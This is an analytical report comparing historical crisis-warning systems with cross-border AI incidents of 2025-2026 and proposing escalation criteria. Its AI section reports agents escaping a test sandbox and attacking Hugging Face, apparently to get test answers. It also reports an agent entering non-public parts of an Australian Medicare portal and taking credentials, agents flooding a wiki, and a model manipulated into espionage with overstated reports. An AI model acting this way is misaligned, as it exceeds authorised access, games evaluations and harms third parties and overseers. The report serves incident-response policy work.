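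The centre's most important message came on 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. The Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell the Russians about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia." President Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day.

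Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Boris Yeltsin's forces went on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered activating the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry of the launch in advance, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the Defence Ministry. Norway had no link to the Russian centre, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent there would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre is inside the Defence Ministry, but it is a guess about one case, and Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, is not a neutral judge. They acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear war.

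The centres continued to work after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022 Russia sent 891 notifications under New START and the United States sent 1,182, close to the usual level. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and later that year officials told TIME that total Russian notifications would probably fall below 10 per cent of their 2019 level. Test messages and missile launch notices continued. The American centre was still working around the clock in December 2024, according to Gamberini (2024) in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*.

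New START expired on 5 February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia agreed that same week to re-establish talks between their armed forces, but in August Kommersant found no arms-control dialogue under way. A channel can evidently outlast the treaty it serves, but it then carries much less information. Each side knows less about what the other's forces normally do and may find it harder to interpret an unusual move.

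### Two calls that China did not take

Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that a warning channel needs somebody to quickly pick up the message and pass it to the right agencies. The United States has twice failed to get even an answer from China after a military incident, each time for a different reason.

Just after nine in the morning on Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed at a naval air base on the island 26 minutes later, and China detained its crew of 24. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, began calling the Foreign Ministry at once, but nobody would take his calls. These were ordinary diplomatic calls, although popular accounts sometimes say he used a military hotline.

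The ministry received Prueher that evening. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, said in an interview published by ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, that the meeting was at seven o'clock. Prueher told The Wire China (2026) that the urgent summons came at about nine. Both men were speaking years later, but by either account the Americans waited at least ten hours. China issued its first public statement about 13 hours after the collision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

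Johnson's explanation is that China had no equivalent of the State Department's all-night operations centre. He heard later that President Jiang Zemin and most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Prueher thinks Chinese officials did not like to talk to anyone before they had settled their position. Both may be right, but a duty officer would have solved only the problem Johnson describes, because a person who answers the telephone still cannot say much for a government that has not made up its mind.

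To handle such incidents, the two countries had set up a hotline between their governments in 1998, and their armed forces had signed a maritime consultation agreement the same year. The Congressional Research Service calls that agreement a loose framework for discussing how to avoid incidents. Neither enabled the Americans to talk to Chinese officials that Sunday. The Foreign Ministry's promises also did not bind the armed forces. The ministry told the Americans that they could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on 3 April.

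The negotiators then spent two days arguing about whose fault the collision was. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist who had worked in the White House, advised Prueher that Beijing would never accept the blame. Prueher dropped the subject, and the talks moved on to the wording of a letter. The United States said it was sorry for the pilot's death and sorry that the base had not heard the plane's request to land. China released the crew after 11 days. Prueher had also used two private contacts close to Jiang when he suspected the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his views accurately.

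In 2023 China refused a crisis call that it had the means to answer. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Americans said it was spying, and the Chinese said it was a stray weather balloon. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined (CNN, 2023). The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* describes the call as unanswered, but both governments said that China had turned it down. The Hindu quoted a Chinese spokesman as saying that the use of force against a civilian airship had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks.

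This was a consistent policy. In August 2022 China had cancelled several regular military talks with the United States to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two presidents did not agree to resume them until November 2023. American officials regard crisis calls as most useful when relations are bad, whereas China treats agreeing to talk as a concession it can withhold. Many Chinese analysts also say that a reliable hotline would encourage more American patrols near China's coast by making them safer.

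Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages without oversight by senior officials. But China has exchanged missile-launch notices with Russia, and military data with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours under border agreements of 1996 and 1997. It therefore seems willing to send notices on a fixed schedule to states it trusts. Taking a call during a quarrel with the United States is much harder, because somebody in Beijing must decide what taking it would signify.

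### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The hotline and the risk reduction centres let governments warn each other if they wish. The 1986 Chernobyl accident convinced many of them that warning should be a legal duty. The main events, in Moscow time, were as follows.

- **26 April, 01:23.** Reactor number four at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test.
- **27 April, 14:00.** Buses began to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the station, about 36 hours after the explosion.
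- **28 April, morning.** Radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes checked their own reactors, worked out from the wind that the source lay in the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow, where officials at first said they knew nothing.
- **28 April, 21:00.** Soviet television read out a statement of a few sentences, almost 68 hours after the explosion.
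- **14 May.** Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, spoke about the accident on television for the first time.

The Soviet authorities could have warned their neighbours on the first day of the Chernobyl accident. No treaty required them to, and they were keeping the news from their own citizens as well. Other countries lost more than two days in which they could have told farmers to keep cattle indoors and parents not to give children fresh milk.

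Diplomats then moved fast. Experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in July and August, and the agency's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. It came into force a month later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), uses Chernobyl as an example of a disaster that made possible what Cold War tension had blocked. It attributes the success partly to the shock and partly to the IAEA, which gave the two sides a place to negotiate. The experts could also start from voluntary guidelines on the same subject, which the agency had published in 1985.

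The convention applies to accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The government concerned must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected what happened, where and when. It must then supply further details, such as the likely cause, the weather and the measures it is taking. Every party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open at all hours.

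The convention requires governments to report an accident "forthwith", which lets them decide how soon that is, and it has no penalty for reporting late. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would voluntarily report accidents with them. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city. Russia said little, and several of its monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international network that watches for nuclear tests. The convention has made silence about a civilian accident harder to defend, but it still relies on honest reporting by the government with the most reason to hide the accident.

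### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more exact system for disease, the International Health Regulations. Its members adopted the current version in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, a lethal lung infection. The regulations came into force in 2007 and have 196 parties, each with a national contact point that WHO can reach at any hour.

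A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. Annex 2 to the regulations, which some proposals for AI incidents take as a model, sets out four questions for the assessment:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

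If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. For example, a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is both serious and unexpected, so officials must report it even if they don't know whether it will spread. They can answer all four questions before they know what caused the event or who is to blame.

Officials must notify even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype, without working through the questions first. For a longer list of diseases, including cholera, Ebola and yellow fever, they must always work through the questions but need not always notify.

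WHO can follow up press reports and other unofficial information without waiting for a government to come forward, and the government must give a first answer to its questions within 24 hours. The director-general, advised by a committee of experts, may then declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend what countries should do, though the recommendations are not binding.

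### What happened with COVID-19

A doctor in Wuhan reported several unusual pneumonias to local health officials on 27 December 2019. If the national authorities had learned of them that day, the regulations would have required them to notify WHO by the 30th. Instead, WHO's office in China found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website on the 31st. WHO asked the government for details on 1 January and received them on the 3rd, so the answer took about twice as long as the regulations allow.

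The first warning was therefore only slightly late, but more serious delays followed. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by the first days of January, but it did not become public until the 11th. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until the 20th. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on the 30th, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so a week earlier, and that most governments wasted February even after the declaration.

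The regulations produced an alarm within about a month but gave nobody the authority to coordinate the response, which Chatham House calls "reactive improvisation". Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed strict quarantines. Governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other for the outbreak. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

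WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems. They also set up a committee to help countries carry out their duties. The deadlines for assessment and notification stayed the same, and recommendations are still not binding.

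The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty. It had announced in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, and the one-year notice period ended in January 2026. States outside WHO can be parties to the regulations, which set up the world's most detailed warning system. But it is now legally unclear whether the United States, one of the powers whose participation matters most, still has a duty to notify.

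### Central banks and leaders in 2008

In 2020, WHO could warn governments but could not act for them, whereas central banks had the power to act themselves in the 2008 financial crisis.

On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and banks almost stopped lending to each other. European banks were in particular danger because they had taken out short-term dollar loans to buy American mortgage investments. They now had to repay the dollars and could not borrow more. Their central banks could create unlimited euros, pounds or Swiss francs, but not dollars.

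The solution was the swap line, an arrangement by which two central banks exchange currencies for a fixed time.

1. A foreign central bank gives the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, an amount of its own currency and receives dollars at the market rate.
2. It lends the dollars to banks in its own country and bears the loss if they fail to repay.
3. On an agreed date, up to three months later, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign one pays interest.

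The Federal Reserve had opened dollar swap lines with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007. Three days after Lehman's failure, it enlarged them and added the central banks of Britain, Canada and Japan. By the end of October 2008 it had lines with 14 central banks and had removed the limit on how much four of them could draw. Its existing legal powers allowed it to do this without a vote in Congress. More than 580 billion dollars were outstanding at the peak in December 2008, and the borrowers repaid everything.

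On 8 October the Federal Reserve and the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced interest-rate cuts together. All but the Swiss cut by half a percentage point. A bank that cuts alone may weaken its currency or seem to be panicking, and a joint announcement reduces both risks. The governors could arrange it in confidence because they already met regularly in Basel and each bank could decide for itself. China's central bank cut its rate by 0.27 percentage points the same day but did not sign the joint statement.

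The dollars were more effective than the rate cut. Share prices kept falling, and the American market had one of its worst weeks ever. The panic eased only after governments promised in mid-October to put public money into their banks, something central banks had no authority to do on this scale.

G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, met in Washington on 14 and 15 November, two months after Lehman's failure. Unlike central banks, they could promise new laws and public spending. They adopted a plan of 47 measures, many about future regulation, and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By March, the World Bank found that 17 of the 20 members had restricted trade since the crisis began. But the summit started a process that led to stricter rules on bank capital and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. Chatham House points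 out that poorer countries had little say in these reforms, though the crisis hurt them too.

The central banks therefore contained much of the damage in days, while the leaders dealt with causes over months and years. In 2013 the Federal Reserve and five other central banks also made their swap lines permanent, so they will not need to negotiate them in the next crisis. None of the 14 swap lines in 2008 was with China or Russia.

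### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that scrambles a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It began to spread on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and moved from one machine to the next without anyone opening an email. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and built a tool to exploit it, which unknown hackers published that April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

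Within a day, WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. In England, it affected about a third of National Health Service hospital trusts. Some trusts found their files locked. Others switched off their own systems because, as Chatham House notes, they had not received central advice early enough. Hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion.

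Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in the west of England, stopped it that afternoon. He noticed that the program tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and he registered the address for about 11 dollars to track infections. It turned out that the program spread only if it got no reply. New copies now got one and shut down, a little over seven hours after the first infections.

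Hutchins had no official authority and needed none, because anyone may buy an unused web address. He did not know beforehand what the purchase would do. He could not have stopped the program this way if its makers had left out the check for that address, and versions without the check appeared soon afterwards. The purchase also did not unlock files that WannaCry had already locked.

Private companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which was less than a year old, handled the rest of the response in Britain. They shared information informally with experts they already knew. Chatham House thinks this was possible because the crisis was limited and technical enough for experts to manage without negotiations between political leaders. Responders did not need to establish who was responsible before containing the attack, and the United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea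 in December, seven months later.

Britain reorganised its defences afterwards, but little changed internationally, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. It also says worldwide criticism helped to clarify that states should not attack hospitals. That seems generous, since ransomware gangs, including some whose host countries tolerate them, have attacked many hospitals since.

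### Authority and speed

The cases vary greatly in speed, and the people who acted fastest generally needed no one else's permission.

| Case | Trigger | Time taken | Authority to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US message to Russia, 2001 | American forces on high alert | Same day | US deputy secretary of state | No Russian alarm |
| US-China air collision, 2001 | Crash near Hainan | At least 10 hours to a first meeting | China's top leaders | Crew home after 11 days |
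| US-China balloon, 2023 | American fighter shot it down | Call refused | China's Defence Ministry | No conversation |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Reactor explosion | Almost 68 hours to a public statement | Soviet leadership | Neighbours warned too late; convention within five months |
| COVID-19, 2019-20 | Cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan | 30 days from WHO's first information to its emergency declaration | WHO to warn; each government to act | Uncoordinated national measures |
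| Swap lines, 2008 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | 3 days to the first enlargement | Central banks | Dollar shortage eased |
| Joint rate cut, 2008 | The same | 23 days | Central banks | Markets continued to fall |
| G20 summit, 2008 | The same | 2 months | Heads of government | Long-term reforms |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Self-spreading ransomware | About 7 hours | None needed | Original version stopped |

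Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the response to COVID-19 lacked four conditions that had helped in the 2008 financial crisis. In their account, the harm in 2008 fell on all the major economies alike, institutions already existed, experts understood how the crisis spread, and authority was concentrated in a few officials. They do not claim to offer a full survey of crises, and their three case studies are too few to show which condition matters most.

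The claim about equal harm is the weakest. The 2008 financial crisis began in the United States and did the most damage to American and European banks, while China's banks came through it fairly well. The virus threatened every country, but governments cooperated less in 2020 than in 2008, partly because they disputed where it had come from and could blame each other.

Institutions cannot explain the difference either, because WHO had a staff, a treaty and an emergency committee. But it could not order anyone to act, whereas each central bank could decide on its own to lend or cut rates. This makes authority the most convincing of the four conditions. It also fits Chernobyl and the Hainan collision, where officials who knew what had happened had to wait for their superiors. However, delegated authority works only for the measures it covers. Central banks could supply money but could not use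 taxpayers' funds to rescue insolvent banks.

Trust also mattered. The Federal Reserve gave swap lines only to central banks in friendly countries. China's rate cut on 8 October was the closest the joint action came to including a rival. China had its own reasons to cut, since its exports were slowing, and it could do so without sharing information or relying on another government to act.

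## What cross-border AI incidents have looked like

In the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, private companies held much of the evidence and most of the means of stopping the harm, and governments sometimes learned of the incidents weeks later. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, the central banks could see the shortage of dollars and had the power to relieve it. Useful questions about each AI incident are when it began, who noticed it, when the developer knew, when the affected government found out, and who could stop it.

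### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, ran a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model by giving it research questions to answer from public sources. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. According to a company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model then found a way into non-public parts of the site, where it read internal files and source code while still looking for the figure.

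This happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Services Australia noticed nothing. OpenAI did not notice either until the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to search the records of earlier training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The government therefore heard 83 days after the access, and at least 29 days after the developer knew. (The figure of 84 days comes from combining the American date of the access with the Australian date of the email.)

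The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On Tuesday 15 September, after a weekend, they confirmed the flaw and rated the incident's impact as low. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the site offline at six that evening. Two days later the Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but only for the following week.

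The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's aide had asked Services Australia by text message whether anyone had told the institute, and the agency's security chief replied that nobody had.

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and the site held mostly aggregate statistics. But the company's first account was unreliable. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys), and a briefing for the minister repeated this on the 18th. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's account of that statement, the material the agent retrieved included credentials.

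Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, first said the agents' dealings with three other Australian public bodies appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI then disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key at one of them, the Victorian Department of Health. It was unclear whether outsiders should have been able to see the information the agents obtained.

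At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that OpenAI didn't go to ministers because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts.

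Kwon said OpenAI would now notify people even if it did not fully understand what had happened, and that it had told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. This suggests the company could have warned Services Australia in August. It could hardly have done so in June, because it did not yet have the live monitoring that caught the later breach.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the test in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep agents off the open internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They targeted Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, as a possible source of the test answers. They found login details that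 people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of the company's live systems.

In its timeline of the attack, Hugging Face says it thinks the agents were trying to cheat on a test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of that timeline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

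OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings the company received before the escape. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call investigated and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI responded to a second alert on 5 July by taking the affected server offline and fixing several weaknesses, but it resumed the tests on 7 July. The report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were passing messages to each other.

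Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own monitoring. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still did not know which model was behind them.

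On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, and at first it saw no connection to the Hugging Face attack. On the 20th its investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its response, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI began shutting down the test that day and announced its responsibility on the 21st. On the 25th it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

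Hugging Face therefore contained the attack on its systems a week before the developer recognised the agents as its own. It first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

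Much of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. The company commissioned an outside review from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier warnings and the company's response after the attack. The dates of first contact between Hugging Face and OpenAI are more reliable, since both companies were involved.

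Both companies are American, so the attack was largely a domestic matter. It became international through the search that followed. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that agents in the same incident had also used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. The company said it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on it. Few governments could conduct such a search themselves, and none could without the company's records.

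### A German wiki and Anthropic's tests

The people who notice an incident may have no connection to the developer or any government. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published a report on 4 September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

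The harm was slight, but the case raises doubts about voluntary disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not quite address the allegation about executives. It did not say when it had learned of the posts. The company argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework.

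Anthropic has had similar accidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach was in April. One model had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

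OpenAI and Anthropic both took weeks or months to disclose some of their accidents, so one company's mishandled email does not fully explain the delay over Medicare. Developers run an enormous number of tests, and an agent that goes to the wrong website may look much like one carrying out its task.

### A spying campaign

Anthropic was the first to notice the espionage campaign that it made public on 13 November 2025. In mid-September it had detected suspicious accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it investigated the operation, closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

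The operators targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They got the model to help by presenting the operation as legitimate security work. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model's reports overstated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check them.

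Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the operators belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Some security researchers objected that its report contained too little technical detail for others to check. Anthropic knew what the account users had asked for, but to link them to a government it had to interpret other evidence, most of which it did not publish. The attribution may well be right. But it would be hard to start a discussion from it in a forum that included China, because China routinely denies sponsoring such attacks and the accusation came from an American company, on evidence that the other members could not inspect.

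### Grok and the separate regulators

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 many users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them nearly naked or in sexual poses. Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children.

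The victims, journalists and officials could all see the images, so no government needed a warning from the developer. Authorities then acted one by one in January 2026.

- **2 January.** India gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done, and French ministers referred the images to prosecutors.
- **5 January.** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said that it had urgently contacted the company.
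- **8 January.** The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok.
- **9 January.** X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, though people could still use Grok's separate app.
- **10-11 January.** Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- **12 January.** Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- **14 January.** X announced that Grok on the network would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.
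- **26 January.** The European Commission opened its own formal investigation.

Separate pressure seems to have worked, since the company changed the product for users everywhere about two weeks after the flood of images began. A joint demand in the first days might have worked sooner, but the governments had different laws on sexual images and different powers over the company. Indonesia could block the service at once, while the European Commission had to build a case. It is impossible to tell which government's action, if any, prompted the change.

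### How long each step took

| Incident | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Access until OpenAI's internal record | At most 54 days |
| Medicare portal | Internal record until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| Medicare portal | Email until staff saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| Medicare portal | Email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Access until the site went offline | 88 days |
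| Hugging Face | Agents' escape until OpenAI found the link | 12 days |
| Hugging Face | Start of the break-in until OpenAI found the link | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | Victim's public disclosure until OpenAI found the link | 4 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest breach until public disclosure | 3 to 4 months |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic's first detection until its public report | About 2 months |
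| Grok | Start of the surge until the first restriction | About 11 days |
| Grok | Start of the surge until the wider restriction | About 16 days |

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before the government knew about the incident. Even instant communication between Australian offices would have saved at most nine of the 92 days. In the espionage case, Anthropic warned the affected organisations well before it told the public, so the figure is less troubling than it looks.

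### Accident, misuse and mass harm

These incidents fall into three classes.

- An accident, in which a system does something its developer did not intend. The Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face, the wiki posts and the breaches in Anthropic's tests belong here.
- Misuse by a state or criminal, in which people deliberately direct an AI system to do harm. The espionage campaign is the example.
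- Mass harm from a product, in which a service on general sale injures a very large number of people. Many of Grok's users also meant to do harm, but the scale came from a function that the company had offered to everyone.

A government may be unable to tell an accident from misuse when it most needs to know. Hugging Face reported the breach of its systems as a crime and suspected that somebody had removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight one. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not say until 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The accident had looked like misuse for five days after the public disclosure. If the target had been a Chinese or Russian ministry, its government could have spent those days preparing to retaliate.

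Public records may not clear up such confusion either. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, groups OpenAI's, Meta's and Anthropic's models together. Its summary is marked as AI-generated. A hurried reader could conclude that all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face.

The incidents also unfolded at a different pace from a regional crisis. In 1914 every government knew about the murder in Sarajevo from the first day, more than three weeks before the ultimatum. In the accidents, the harmful act took very little time but often went undiscovered for much longer. The agent was inside the Medicare site before most Australians were awake, and ministers learned of it three months later. The attack on Hugging Face was over in a weekend. The espionage campaign left more time, because people still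 chose the targets and checked the results, but it was meant to stay secret. The Grok case came closest to the pace of a regional crisis, with harm building up in public over days and weeks.

Attribution is usually easier in a regional crisis than after an AI incident, though the plot behind the Sarajevo murder was an exception. In 1913 nobody doubted whose army was in Scutari, and the powers argued about whether it had a right to be there. After an AI accident, the victim may have a full record of the attack and still need the developer to recognise its own system. Misuse also raises the question of who was giving the orders, which the developer's records may not show. Attribution was not a problem with Grok, because everyone knew which company had made it.

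These incidents also differ from the 1914 crisis in who could stop them. The governments of 1914 could halt their own armies, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could only block them from its own systems. In the Grok case, a government could block the service within its borders, but only xAI could change it worldwide.

State-sponsored misuse is closest to the older pattern, because the government directing the operators can tell them to stop. Anthropic could close their accounts, but it could not prevent them from moving to an open-weight model, which no company can switch off once people have copies. Criminals can make the same move, and they have no government directing them that could tell them to stop.

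The developers in all these cases are American. China could not have ordered any of them to stop, and the United States would have the same problem with an agent from a Chinese laboratory. It would have to ask Beijing to believe the warning, find the company and make it act.

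## When an AI incident calls for an international response

Before one government asks a rival to shut down an agent, someone has to decide that the incident is serious enough to raise. Escalation criteria are rules, agreed in advance, for when a company or national authority must pass an incident to the international level. If the threshold is too low, the forum gets more minor cases than it can handle, but if it is too high, for example a certain number of deaths, the forum meets only after the harm is done. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off when AI's role in an incident is unclear. Escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and make governments take the process less seriously, while waiting can let avoidable harm spread.

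### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations from AI laws and from emergency rules in fields such as health and finance. They kept eight and arranged them as a flowchart. An assessor works through these criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments mobilise internationally. "Alert" means that they share information or help a country that lacks the capacity to respond. "Discard" means that no international action follows, although national authorities may still act.

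1. Was an AI system among the causes? The assessor also records how confident the answer is, and keeps a doubtful case open while gathering more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military systems, but the framework has no exclusions.
3. Is there an immediate danger? Three events escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; somebody takes the weights of a dangerous model (the learned numbers that allow anyone to run it) and nobody has confirmed their containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
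4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for related incidents within about 30 days if they share a technical component, 60 days if they share a type of use or group of victims, and 90 days if different models behave in the same way. Related incidents count as one, with their harm added together.
5. How severe is the harm? The assessor picks from ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and grades each on a five-level scale. Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") in any category escalates.
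6. Does the spread of the incident require international coordination? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions escalates. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if another country must act to contain it or if it is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others? If so, the incident escalates even after containment.
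8. Was it a near miss? An alert follows if severe harm was narrowly avoided and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. The assessor discards everything else.

For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues express irreversibility as a number, *D*, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. Nobody can know *D* in the first hours, so the assessor starts with the worst value that fits the first reports and revises it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, it is valuable to keep options open until better information arrives. Starting with a high grade lets governments stand down later, whereas they may lose the chance to respond if they grade an incident too low.

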